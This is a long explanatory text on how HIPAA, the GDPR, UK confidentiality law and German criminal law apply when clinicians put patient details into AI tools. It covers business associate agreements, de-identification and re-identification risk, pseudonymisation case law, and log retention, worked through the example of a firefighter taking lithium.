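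A BAA for the product does not cover every feature. It excludes "Improved memory", which draws on a user's past chats, as well as browser use in the cloud and scheduled tasks triggered by events in connected apps. Hospital administrators can switch these features on, but staff must not enter PHI when using them. Web search is covered because OpenAI uses its own search index for these workspaces and doesn't pass queries to outside search companies.

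A vendor that signs a business associate agreement (BAA) must protect patients' protected health information (PHI) and use it only as the contract and the law allow. In the November 2024 version of its BAA, OpenAI agrees to hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions, report improper disclosures and, if asked when the contract ends, certify that it has returned or destroyed all PHI. It may also use PHI for its own management and legal duties. The customer promises that it has obtained any consents the law requires. OpenAI caps its liability at $1 million or three times the customer's annual fees, whichever is greater.

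Vendors' terms vary widely. The American Psychiatric Association's *Patient Privacy and Security* contrasts a business associate agreement (BAA) that lets the company own patient data, store it indefinitely and use it to develop AI with one that allows none of these. The first kind looks legally doubtful even if signed, because HHS bars business associates from using patient data for their own independent purposes.

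### How much of the chart to send

A BAA permits the hospital to send PHI, but not to send as much as it likes. Under the *minimum necessary* rule, covered entities must take reasonable steps to limit what they use, disclose or request to what the purpose requires. Clinicians often think the rule doesn't apply to treatment, which is only partly true. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* lists six exceptions:

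- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and a provider's requests for that purpose
- disclosures to the patient
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorised
- those needed to comply with HIPAA's administrative simplification rules, such as its standards for electronic claims
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement
- those that other laws require

The first exception depends on who receives the information. HHS's *FAQ 208* says that disclosures between providers for treatment are exempt, but uses for treatment inside the hospital are not. The physician can send the firefighter's whole chart when she phones a toxicologist at another hospital. If she asks an AI vendor the same question, the rule applies because the vendor is not a provider.

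The model can assess a lithium dose without the man's name, so including it is hard to justify even under a BAA. A chart-connected assistant is different because it needs the patient's identity to open the right chart. HHS gives hospitals wide discretion and is unlikely to pursue one over a single unnecessary name, but the physician loses nothing by leaving it out. OpenAI's 2024 agreement states that all the PHI OpenAI receives is the minimum necessary, so the hospital, and in practice whoever is typing, must judge which details are needed.

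### An agreement signed without authority

US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists can use ChatGPT for Clinicians free once they verify their licence. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, they can review and sign a BAA in the settings menu. OpenAI tells them not to enter PHI unless a BAA is in place and they are authorised to sign it for their account. They can also open a personal account when their employer already uses ChatGPT for Healthcare. An employed physician could therefore sign a BAA without the hospital knowing.

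The 2024 text of the agreement requires the customer to be a covered entity or a business associate. As a hospital employee treating the firefighter, she is normally neither, because the hospital is the covered entity and a member of its workforce is not its business associate. Unless the hospital has authorized her to sign for it, it still has no written assurances from OpenAI and is in violation much as it was with the consumer chatbot. She may also have falsely promised OpenAI that all the necessary permissions are in place.

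The agreement she signed may still help the patient, because OpenAI has accepted HIPAA's limits on his data and could hardly argue that it didn't expect to receive PHI through a product for clinicians. He is probably better protected than he would be if she had used a consumer chatbot, although his hospital is no more compliant.

Whether a physician can sign a business associate agreement (BAA) herself depends on how she is employed. A physician with her own practice who bills insurers electronically is a covered entity and can sign. Many American emergency physicians work for a separate medical group under contract to the hospital. The group may then be the covered entity for their work, and someone with authority in the group could sign, but the hospital can still forbid using the tool with its patients' records. Schoolcraft and colleagues call the question of individual BAAs legally complex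 and leave it unsettled, but they note that most hospitals require institutional approval whatever the clinician has signed.

### A model the hospital runs itself

Now suppose the hospital runs a downloaded language model on its own servers. The query never leaves the hospital, so this is a use, and the treatment allowance covers it. The company that built the model receives no patient information, so the hospital doesn't need a BAA with it. Including the firefighter's name does not by itself break the law. The minimum necessary rule still applies, but the hospital can satisfy it with a policy that gives treating staff access to entire records.

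The hospital still has duties under HIPAA's Security Rule, which requires risk assessments, access controls and staff training. If it left the log where any employee could open it, the hospital alone would be responsible for the violation.

A hospital is running an AI tool itself only if no outside company handles the queries. If it rents machines from a cloud company and they store the queries, the cloud company is a business associate and needs a BAA. Software on a hospital computer can also send text elsewhere. For example, one version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, runs on the customer's own machine but transmits data to OpenAI for processing. A BAA with OpenAI covers the data that reaches OpenAI, and the customer is responsible for the rest.

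A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, requires health care organisations to keep electronic health records physically in the United States or its territories from January 2026, including records that a cloud company stores for them. HIPAA has no such rule. A model running in a Dallas hospital meets the requirement, but a vendor that stores queries abroad might not, depending on whether a stored query counts as part of an electronic health record.

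### The European Union's ban and its exception for care

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, not only those in health care. It does not distinguish between use and disclosure in the same way. Reading a chart, storing it and sending it to a vendor are all *processing*, so a hospital that keeps the query on its own servers still has to justify processing the data.

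Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing health data, with exceptions. The exception for care, Article 9(2)(h), allows processing necessary for diagnosis or treatment, on the basis of EU or national law or a contract with a health professional. Whoever processes the data must be under a legal duty of secrecy or work under the responsibility of a professional who is. The hospital also needs an ordinary legal ground under Article 6, such as carrying out a public task.

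The hospital is the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to process the data. A vendor that only follows the hospital's instructions is a *processor*. Article 28 requires a contract between them, similar to a BAA, that obliges the vendor to act only on documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, get permission before using subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the vendor uses the data for its own purposes, such as selecting advertisements based on the firefighter's illness, it becomes a controller for that processing. It then needs its own exception to the ban, and the exception for treatment won't cover advertising.

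Before starting any processing that is likely to be high-risk, the controller must write a *data protection impact assessment*, setting out the risks and how it will reduce them. Article 35 gives large-scale processing of health data as an example, so a hospital-wide chat tool will almost certainly need an assessment. The GDPR's preamble says that an individual doctor's handling of her own patients' data should not count as large-scale, so a doctor practising alone may not need one.

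If a clinician at a hospital in Lyon entered a patient's name and details into a consumer chatbot, the hospital, as controller, would be breaking the law. The chatbot company has accepted no duty of secrecy towards the patient and has no processor contract with the hospital, and the name isn't needed. A vendor's product can be lawful with the right contract, an impact assessment and a legal basis for any transfer outside the EU. The hospital's own model needs neither the contract nor the transfer, but it still needs the Article 9 exception and, usually, the assessment. Leaving out the name matters in all three cases, because the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary has no exemption for treatment.

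### Two breaches that reached regulators

The Dutch data protection authority warned about chatbots on 6 August 2024, after several organisations reported data breaches. In one, a general practice employee put patients' medical details into a chatbot, although the practice did not allow this. The law firm Alston & Bird mentions a second report, from a telecom company whose employee entered a file of customers' addresses.

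According to the authority's notice, reposted in Privacy-Web's *Let op gebruik AI chatbot kan leiden tot datalekken*, entering personal data into an AI chatbot against the employer's rules is a data breach. If the employer's policy allows it, there is no breach, but the practice is often still illegal. Giving staff permission doesn't solve the problem, because the fault then lies in the employer's policy instead of the employee's act. Under the GDPR, the employer must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

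Patient data can also reach an AI tool without anyone typing it in. Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026) describes a letter of 27 October 2025 in which Ontario's privacy commissioner addressed such a case. In September 2024, the transcription tool Otter.ai automatically recorded and transcribed an online meeting in which a hospital's liver specialists were discussing patients.

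The tool belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in 2023. DWW's *An Otter Disaster* explains that he had joined meetings with his personal email address, against hospital policy, and that nobody had removed him from the recurring invitation. In 2024 he used the same address to open an Otter.ai account.

An AI bot recorded a doctors' meeting and sent seven patients' names, diagnoses and treatment details to a list of 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital, according to HCAMag's *AI bot sends confidential info to hospital patients after recording doctors’ meeting*. Fifty-three confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, but the hospital could not confirm deletion by the rest. An up-to-date invitation list would have prevented the disclosure. A good contract with an approved vendor would not have, since the hospital had never chosen the tool.

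### The United Kingdom's second test

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so the ban, the exception for care, processor contracts and impact assessments all apply there. British hospitals must also satisfy the common-law duty of confidence, which judges developed separately from data protection law. Under this duty, a doctor can share what a patient told her if the patient consents, the law requires it or a strong public interest justifies it.

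Consent to share confidential information for a patient's own care can be implied. A man who comes to an emergency department for treatment implicitly agrees that the people treating him will share the information they need, provided he would reasonably expect it and has not objected. This is easily confused with consent under the GDPR, which must be explicit for health data and which hospitals rarely use as their basis for care. A hospital must satisfy both the duty of confidence and data protection law, and it can rely on implied consent for the first and Article 9(2)(h) of the GDPR for the second.

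If a vendor works under contract and uses the text only to answer the physician, it resembles the outside laboratory that tests the firefighter's blood. Implied consent probably covers this use, although it depends on what patients expect, and many will not expect an AI company to be involved. It cannot reasonably cover a consumer chatbot whose owner keeps the text for its own purposes. If the physician entered a patient's details there, the hospital would breach both the duty of confidence and data protection law, and she would breach her own duty to the patient. Implied consent does not cover product testing either. In the Royal Free case, the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, rejected it as the basis for giving patient records to DeepMind to test an app.

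### Germany's criminal rule

In Germany, a doctor could be prosecuted personally under Section 203 of the Criminal Code for revealing, without authority, a secret she learned in her professional role. The usual maximum penalty is a year in prison or a fine. The offence requires intent, so she must know that she is passing on the patient's secret, but she need not want to harm him.

Since a reform in 2017, section 203 has allowed professionals to share secrets with outside service providers, such as IT companies, as far as the service requires. Anyone working for the provider who reveals a secret can then commit the offence, and the doctor is also liable if she failed to make sure that person was bound to secrecy.

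A hospital's contract with an AI vendor can include that undertaking, and a model on the hospital's own servers may not need an outside provider. A consumer chatbot's standard terms are unlikely to include it, and the lithium question can be answered without the man's name. A German physician who typed his name into such a chatbot would risk a criminal charge, whereas her American colleague would more likely face a disciplinary meeting. The general-practice trainees in Germany who mostly used ChatGPT on their own initiative run the same risk if they enter anything that identifies a patient. The risk is probably small, because prosecution normally requires a complaint from the patient, who would first have to learn of the disclosure.

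## When a query identifies a patient

HIPAA and the GDPR both stop applying to health information once nobody can tie it to a person. A clinician who omits only the patient's name from a query is relying on this. The emergency physician did so when she asked about a 41-year-old male firefighter from a town of 6,000 who takes lithium and has a rare metabolic disease. If that description does not identify him, her hospital needs no business associate agreement, and HIPAA does not restrict what the vendor does with the text. Otherwise, the law treats the query much as if she had typed his name.

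### HIPAA's two routes

Under HIPAA, health information is not PHI if it does not identify a person and the hospital has no reasonable basis to believe that anyone could use it to identify someone. HHS accepts two ways of meeting this standard.

*Safe Harbor* is a checklist with a condition attached. The hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

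- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- dates more exact than a year, such as a birth or admission date, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses
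- fingerprints, voice prints and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

Even parts of identifiers count, so a query containing a patient's initials fails the test. The hospital must also have no *actual knowledge* that the remaining information could identify the patient.

Safe Harbor allows the firefighter's age, and "a town of 6,000" doesn't name a place. His job is not on the list of identifiers, although it could fall under the last item, which HHS illustrates with a patient recorded as "current President of State University". The date he came to hospital is a bigger problem. The physician didn't type it, but she asked while he was in the department and the vendor's log records the time of every query, so the log in effect contains the date. On a strict reading, almost no question asked at the bedside would meet Safe Harbor once it reached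 a vendor's log.

HHS defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. A hospital has actual knowledge if a record describes the patient as a "former president of the State University", or if the patient gave birth to an unusually large number of babies and the hospital knew that the press had covered it. Knowing only that researchers have re-identified similar records does not count as actual knowledge.

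That makes the condition fairly lenient. Oddly, a physician who realises that anyone in the town would recognise the firefighter has actual knowledge, while a colleague who never thinks about it may not. HHS limits the advantage of not thinking about it by treating some risks as so obvious that the hospital must have noticed them. Being a firefighter is less obviously identifying than being a university president.

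The other route, *Expert Determination*, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to find and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient is "very small", even with other information the recipient could reasonably get. HHS requires no particular degree. It sets no numerical limit on the risk because the same data can be safe with one recipient and risky with another. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because new data sources keep appearing.

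Physicians can't practically have an expert assess every query, but an expert could assess a whole process in advance, such as a hospital's software for stripping identifiers from queries. HHS warns that both of HIPAA's de-identification methods, expert determination and safe harbor, leave some risk of identification.

### Counting the people who fit

To roughly estimate the firefighter's risk of being identified, suppose a reader of the log knows which town he comes from. About half of the town's 6,000 people are male, so if their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 38 males of each age.

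| What the reader knows | People in the town who fit |
|---|---|
| He lives there | 6,000 |
| He is male | 3,000 |
| He is 41 | 38 |
| He is a firefighter | Perhaps 1 |

The last row depends on the size of the fire department. If it has 20 men aged 20 to 59, there is on average one for every two years of age. Given that one of them is 41, the chance that none of the other 19 is also 41 is about 62%, so a query without his name could still single him out. If two of them are 41, a neighbour will probably know which one goes to the hospital often.

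The physician didn't name the town, but that protects the patient less than it seems to. Her account carries her name and licence-linked number, so the vendor can work out roughly where she practises. If four towns of that size send patients to her hospital, the patient and about two other men fit the description, and a few minutes on the fire departments' websites might be enough to identify him.

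Hospital records can identify a patient even without a name. In the 1990s a Massachusetts state agency released hospital records of state employees with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science, bought the voter roll for Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Six people on it shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode. She later estimated that the combination of postcode, birth date and sex was unique for 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%.

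HHS cites both researchers and gives the figure as "over 50%". These figures are the share of people whom the three facts single out. The share who could actually be found is lower, because putting a name to a record also takes a list that contains both names and the same facts. HHS notes that one such list, the voter roll, is free in North Carolina but costs more than $15,000 in Wisconsin. For the firefighter, a staff page or a neighbour's memory could serve the same purpose.

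Coarser details can make patients harder to identify. According to the same guidance, the combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code is unique for only about four in 10,000 Americans. Statisticians call a data set *k-anonymous* if every record in it fits at least *k* people. HHS does not require a particular value of *k*.

The physician can coarsen the firefighter's details without losing much that bears on the dose:

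| What she typed | Why it matters for lithium | What she could type instead |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Kidneys clear lithium, and they weaken with age | "In his 40s", with his kidney test result |
| Male | Formulas for kidney function use sex | Nothing, if she gives the result |
| Firefighter | Heavy sweating raises lithium levels | "Does heavy physical work in the heat" |
| Town of 6,000 | The town may have no laboratory | "Cannot have a blood test for a week" |
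| Rare metabolic disease | The question turns on it | The same |

Replacing a patient's age and sex with a kidney result is a good way to make a query less identifying. HHS rates laboratory values as low risk because they change from test to test and seldom appear outside health care, whereas a birth date stays the same for life and appears in public records.

The clinician cannot replace the disease with a broader category. Suppose it affects one person in 100,000. In a state of 6 million people, about 60 have it, and seven or eight of them are in their 40s. If one person in ten does hot, heavy work, the expected number who fit the rewritten question is below one, so her patient is probably the only match again. Across the United States, about 40 people would fit.

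The rewritten question therefore hides the patient better if the reader can't tell where it came from. Sending queries under the hospital's account, without the physician's name, protects him more than rewording the question can, although the hospital's location will still narrow the search. Few people could look up who has the disease, but they include other clinicians, insurers and members of a patients' support group.

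### The European test

Under the GDPR, data are personal if they relate to someone who is identified, or whom somebody could identify by *means reasonably likely to be used*. There is no checklist for deciding this. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of European data protection regulators, takes identifying someone to mean distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. In the board's example, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many have dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog, so that person can be distinguished without a name.

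The test excludes a method of identification if it is impossible, illegal, or would take disproportionate time, money and labour, so that its chance of success is insignificant in practice. Looking up a fire department's staff page is legal and takes little effort. If a clinician in Lyon sent the original description of the firefighter to a vendor who knew her hospital, the description would very likely be personal data.

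The board also closes off some easy defences:

- The people who might identify a patient include neighbours, colleagues and rogue employees, as well as the company that holds the data.
- A controller should be wary of arguing that nobody has a motive, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. An engineer who grew up in the town might recognise the man while fixing a fault.
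- A contract that forbids the vendor to identify patients does not count as a legal prohibition. It can only support technical measures.

This is stricter than Safe Harbor, under which a hospital need not assume that recipients have special skills. Whether text is personal data also depends on who holds it, so the rewritten question might be anonymous for a company that receives it with no trace of where it came from, but personal data for the hospital that sent it.

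### When the vendor doesn't have the key

Some hospitals replace a patient's name with a code, such as "patient 4471", and keep the list that links codes to names. This is *pseudonymisation*, because anyone with the list can reverse it. For years European lawyers disagreed about whether coded data count as personal data for a recipient who has no access to the list.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some of them in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court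 annulled its decision.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data should not be regarded as personal "in all cases and for every person". Depending on the circumstances, coding can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data are then not personal for that recipient. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises from their relationship with the organisation that collected it. The court therefore assessed that duty from the collecting agency's side, at the time of collection. The agency should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

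After this ruling, the GDPR still mostly covers coded queries sent to a vendor. The EDPB explains that a processor must judge whether data are personal from the controller's point of view. The hospital has the key to the code, so the query is personal data for the vendor too. Otherwise a hospital could avoid the law by outsourcing.

Whether coded data identify a patient can be judged from the vendor's position only if the vendor decides for itself what to do with the data, as in the board's example of a research institute that receives coded extracts from patient records. The hospital would then need a legal basis for giving patient data to an independent company, and would still have to tell patients about it. Replacing a name with a code also leaves the other details in the text, so "Patient 4471, a 41-year-old firefighter" is as easy to find as before.

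### Whether the EU has changed the definition

The EU had not changed its definition of personal data by late October 2026, but the European Commission had proposed a change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, whether data is personal would depend on whether a specific organisation can identify the person by means it is likely to use. The Commission presented this as writing recent case law into the GDPR.

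In their joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the data protection regulators welcomed much of the package but opposed the new definition of personal data (covered in the National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR*, 2026). They argued that it would narrow the concept further than the court had, and would tempt companies to look for loopholes. The court had said that coded data *may* fall outside the law for some recipients, and had kept the sender's duties in place.

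The member states sided with the regulators. The position they agreed in October keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position, which it had not done by 22 October. The regulators' guidelines are also unfinished. Consultation on the draft ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

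### Removing identifiers from free text

Names are harder to remove from clinical notes, which clinicians often paste into AI tools, than from a spreadsheet, where software can delete the "name" column. HIPAA applies the same standard to both. HHS expects a hospital to remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, as long as it is recognisable as one. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. It also allows a hospital to keep "Newark, NJ" in an intake note if nobody can tell whether it refers to the patient's home, an earlier clinic or the site of a car accident.

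Developers measure software that removes identifiers mainly by its *recall*, the share of real identifiers that it catches. *Precision* is the share of its removals that were identifiers. Missing a name harms the patient's privacy, while removing a drug name by mistake harms the answer. A programmer can describe a telephone number or a date as a pattern, but Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that this doesn't work for people's names. To find the identifiers in 26,306 German discharge summaries, they combined pattern rules with a language model and then checked the results by hand.

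Language models have removed identifying information from clinical text well in some tests and badly in others. *Deidentifying Medical Documents with Local, Privacy-Preserving Large Language Models* (Wiest et al., 2025) used 250 German clinical letters to test models that a hospital can run itself. The best, Llama-3 70B, removed 99.24% of the characters that carried identifying information. *Evaluating GPT models for clinical note de-identification* (Altalla' et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 without giving it any worked examples. Nearly everything GPT-4 removed was an identifier (99% precision), but it missed about one in six identifiers (83% recall).

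Kocaman and colleagues, also in 2025, compared commercial services on 48 expert-labelled documents using F1, a score that combines recall and precision. The product from their own company, John Snow Labs, scored 96%, Microsoft's 91%, Amazon's 83% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 79%. A seller's test of its rivals should be read with some suspicion, but the range of scores is consistent with the other results. All three tests used models that are now old, and newer ones probably do better. The tests also used different notes, languages and scoring methods, so their results can't be used to rank the tools against each other.

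Even software with very high recall leaves identifiers in many notes. Suppose a note contains ten identifiers and the software catches each with a probability of 99%. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so nearly 10% of such notes would still contain at least one identifier.

| Recall for each identifier | Notes with at least one miss, out of ten identifiers |
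|---|---|
| 83% | 84% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

The assumption that misses are independent is weak, because software that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears in a note. At 99% recall, such clustering could reduce the share of notes with a missed identifier to as little as 1%, if the software missed all ten identifiers in those notes and none elsewhere. The share can't exceed 10%, because each of the ten identifiers has a 1% chance of being missed. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the highest possible number of affected notes, though clustered misses expose more about each affected patient.

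At the same recall, a typed question with two identifiers would be left with at least one of them only about 2% of the time. Some misses are also more serious than others, since a leftover surname reveals far more than a leftover admission date.

Software that caught every identifier on its list would still not protect the firefighter, because his job and disease are not on it. Jiang and colleagues found that notes stripped of the usual identifiers still point to their patients, which is a broader version of the same problem. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) add in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that evidence of a trained model reproducing patient information could also cast doubt on a hospital's claim to have no actual knowledge that its data could identify patients.

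### What leaving details out costs

Names, telephone numbers and record numbers are irrelevant to a lithium dose, so removing them does not affect the answer. Exact dates matter only for the intervals between them, and "started ibuprofen three days ago" keeps the interval. Giving an age range instead of an exact age loses some accuracy, but often not much. One common formula for estimating kidney function subtracts the patient's age from 140, so it uses 100 for a man of 40 and 91 for a man of 49. Knowing only that the firefighter is in his 40s introduces an error of at most about 9%, and including his kidney result avoids that error.

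Clinicians may still suspect that a model does better the more patient information it receives. Carolyn Kaufman, the Stanford resident, gets her best lists of diagnoses by entering every data point. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues seemed to support this. GPT-4 alone, given the full case and a prompt written by the researchers, scored well above the doctors. Doctors who could consult it scored barely better than doctors who could not. One possible explanation was that the doctors had given it too little information.

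A study in *npj Digital Medicine* tested that explanation on physicians' chat logs from two randomised trials. The researchers sorted the physicians' input into four styles: pasting the whole case, pasting selected parts, writing their own summary, and typing short questions as they would into a search engine. They found no clear link between style and score, so physicians who shared more of the case did not reliably do better.

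This is encouraging for privacy but far from proof. The trials did not assign the styles, and a physician who already had a good idea of the answer may have typed a short question because she needed only one fact. The cases were also written for the trials and lacked the clutter of a real chart. The trials scored the physicians, who had read the whole case themselves, so a good score does not show that the model's answer was good.

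A direct test would be to give a model the same real cases twice, once in full and once with the identifiers removed or made less specific, and compare the answers. In a similar experiment with training data, Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) trained Swedish clinical models on text in which they had replaced the identifiers with realistic substitutes. The models performed about as well as those trained on the original text, which suggests that models can learn clinical language without the real identifiers. This is weaker evidence about a single patient's query, where one unusual fact can decide the answer.

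In some cases the identifying detail is the clinical evidence. A geneticist may suspect a syndrome from the shape of a child's face, and software can suggest candidates from a photograph. Full-face photographs are on HIPAA's list of identifiers, but blurring the face would remove the features the software needs. Removing the firefighter's rare disease from the query would also remove the clinical evidence. Clinicians with questions like these cannot rely on de-identification and need a tool that may lawfully receive identifiable information.

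## How long queries are kept and whether they belong to the medical record

A tool that may lawfully receive a patient's details may also store them, for anything from a few seconds to years. Hospitals and vendors need logs to work out why a patient came to harm, to catch staff who look up people they aren't treating, and to spot errors that a tool keeps repeating. But data protection law requires them to keep only the data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The firefighter would probably want fewer copies of his health information on other people's computers, but also a record of what his doctor asked if his lithium treatment went wrong.

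### What the law requires them to log

HIPAA's Security Rule requires *audit controls*, meaning hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic PHI. A typical entry for a chart shows who opened it, when and from which machine, which is enough to catch an employee reading her neighbour's test results. For a chat tool, the equivalent entry shows which account sent a query and when. If the assistant can read charts, the entry should also show which ones it opened. The rule doesn't require storing the wording of the query.

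HIPAA is less clear about how long to keep these entries. It requires organisations to keep documentation for six years, which covers written policies and the actions and assessments that the rule requires them to record. Many hospitals also keep audit logs for six years, a cautious choice that the text doesn't plainly require. HIPAA sets no retention period for medical records, leaving that to state law.

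The EU's AI Act has more specific rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the current wording of the three main articles.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The developer, when designing the system | Make it able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works |
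| 19 | The developer, or *provider* | Keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The hospital, or *deployer* | Keep the logs it controls, for the same minimum period |

The six-month minimum applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. National authorities can obtain the developer's logs by making a reasoned request.

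The Act specifies what a log must contain only for certain systems that identify people from their bodies, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the input that led to a match. For a medical tool, Article 12 refers only to "events", so a developer could argue that logging the time, the software version and any warning shown is enough. A regulator investigating a wrong dose might reply that the most important events were the clinician's question and the tool's answer.

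Nobody has had to settle this, because the logging duties don't yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that amended the Act, says late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage of patients. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices among those products. Much clinical decision-support software counts as a medical device in Europe, so the 2028 date applies to most of it.

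Even then, the rules may not fully apply to some tools. The Commission can limit particular duties where product law already gives equal protection. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that systems on sale before the rules begin get a grace period, whose scope the amendments clarified. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use may never count as high-risk, even if many of a hospital's doctors use it.

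### What they must delete

Under the GDPR's *storage limitation* principle, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The law sets no fixed period, so the hospital has to name a purpose for the query log and work out a period from it. The possibility that the log might be useful one day does not count as a purpose.

National law sets retention periods for medical records. French hospitals generally keep them for 20 years after the patient's last visit, and German doctors for 10 years after treatment ends. A French hospital could therefore justify keeping a query for 20 years if it belongs to the medical record, but would struggle to justify more than a few months if it is only part of a software tool's log.

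The GDPR and the AI Act seem to conflict, but a hospital can probably satisfy both by deleting the text of a query sooner than the entry showing that the query took place, which it could keep for six months or longer. A patient can also ask for erasure, though the hospital may refuse where the law requires it to keep the data.

HIPAA has no general equivalent of storage limitation. The duty to delete data comes mainly from the business associate agreement and usually takes effect when that agreement ends. A hospital that signs a vendor's standard terms therefore also accepts a retention period, even if no one there considered it.

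### How one vendor's terms handle it

OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (27 March 2026) is part of the company's BAA. It covers the API, and also ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu if the customer's BAA names them. ChatGPT for Healthcare has a separate guide. For PHI in the API, OpenAI requires "Modified Retention", which comes in two forms. Retention works differently in ChatGPT Enterprise.

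| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps |
|---|---|
| API with *modified abuse monitoring* | No log of the text for abuse monitoring or human review. The customer's tool may still save conversations on OpenAI's servers. |
| API with *zero data retention* | No text saved to disk and none logged for human review, in the functions that qualify |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | The text, for the life of the contract, unless a user deletes it or the customer sets a shorter period |

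Conversations saved under modified abuse monitoring are what OpenAI calls "application state", stored material such as earlier messages that lets software pick up where it left off. A hospital could easily overlook this storage. It could correctly tell patients that OpenAI does not log their details for review, while the hospital's own tool keeps a copy of every conversation on OpenAI's servers.

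Even under *zero data retention*, if a tool uses a function or type of input that doesn't qualify, OpenAI may retain the text as application state, though it doesn't log it. The hospital also has to check that the setting is active for the account and project that send the query, because a programmer who connects a new tool to the wrong project could unknowingly send PHI without that protection.

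Even with the setting on, OpenAI's software may screen each query for signs of abuse and keep the result indefinitely. The result can include the type of check, the date, a count and a confidence score, but no part of the text and no summary of it. This is a small intrusion for the firefighter, since a self-harm score of 0.7 on a hospital's account reveals nothing about him. The results matter more to the hospital, because if they point to persistent or serious violations, OpenAI may withdraw the setting and end the BAA, and the hospital must then stop sending PHI. Emergency physicians ask about overdoses and poisons every day, so a hospital should ask how OpenAI distinguishes their questions from abuse.

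By default, Enterprise keeps the text for the length of the contract, which may be years, unless someone acts. But any user can delete a conversation, so a physician could erase her question about lithium after the patient returned in a coma. OpenAI leaves monitoring and backup to the customer. A hospital that wants dependable evidence therefore has to arrange its own copy, whichever product it buys.

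OpenAI also forbids customers to use the service to maintain PHI as part of a *designated record set*, HIPAA's term for the records a patient has a right to see. Hospitals must in effect keep the official record elsewhere, which makes sense for a software company that doesn't want to answer patients' requests. Whether a hospital can comply depends on what the term covers.

### Whether a query is part of the record

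The *legal medical record* is the version a hospital treats as official, and the hospital largely decides what goes into it. Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* describes how health systems using AI must now decide which transcripts, prompts, confidence scores and alternative recommendations to include along with each finished note.

Federal law defines the designated record set, and a hospital's policy cannot narrow it. Bricker reproduces the definition, which covers medical and billing records and any other records that the hospital uses, "in whole or in part", to make decisions about individuals. These records count even if someone else maintains them for the hospital, and HHS confirms that patients' right of access covers records held by a business associate.

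On that wording, the firefighter has a strong claim. The physician asked the question to decide his dose, the answer influenced her decision, and a vendor stores the question and answer for the hospital. If the hospital uses ChatGPT Enterprise with the default settings, the conversation arguably becomes part of the designated record set once she relies on it. The hospital would then have broken its promise to OpenAI by using the product for its intended purpose.

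The argument against treating queries as part of the medical record is that doctors have always consulted sources that never entered the chart. Nobody expects a patient to receive the textbook page a doctor read or a transcript of the doctor's chat with a colleague. The note records the decision and the reasons for it. Anesi's case for giving clinicians a private place for their thoughts also applies.

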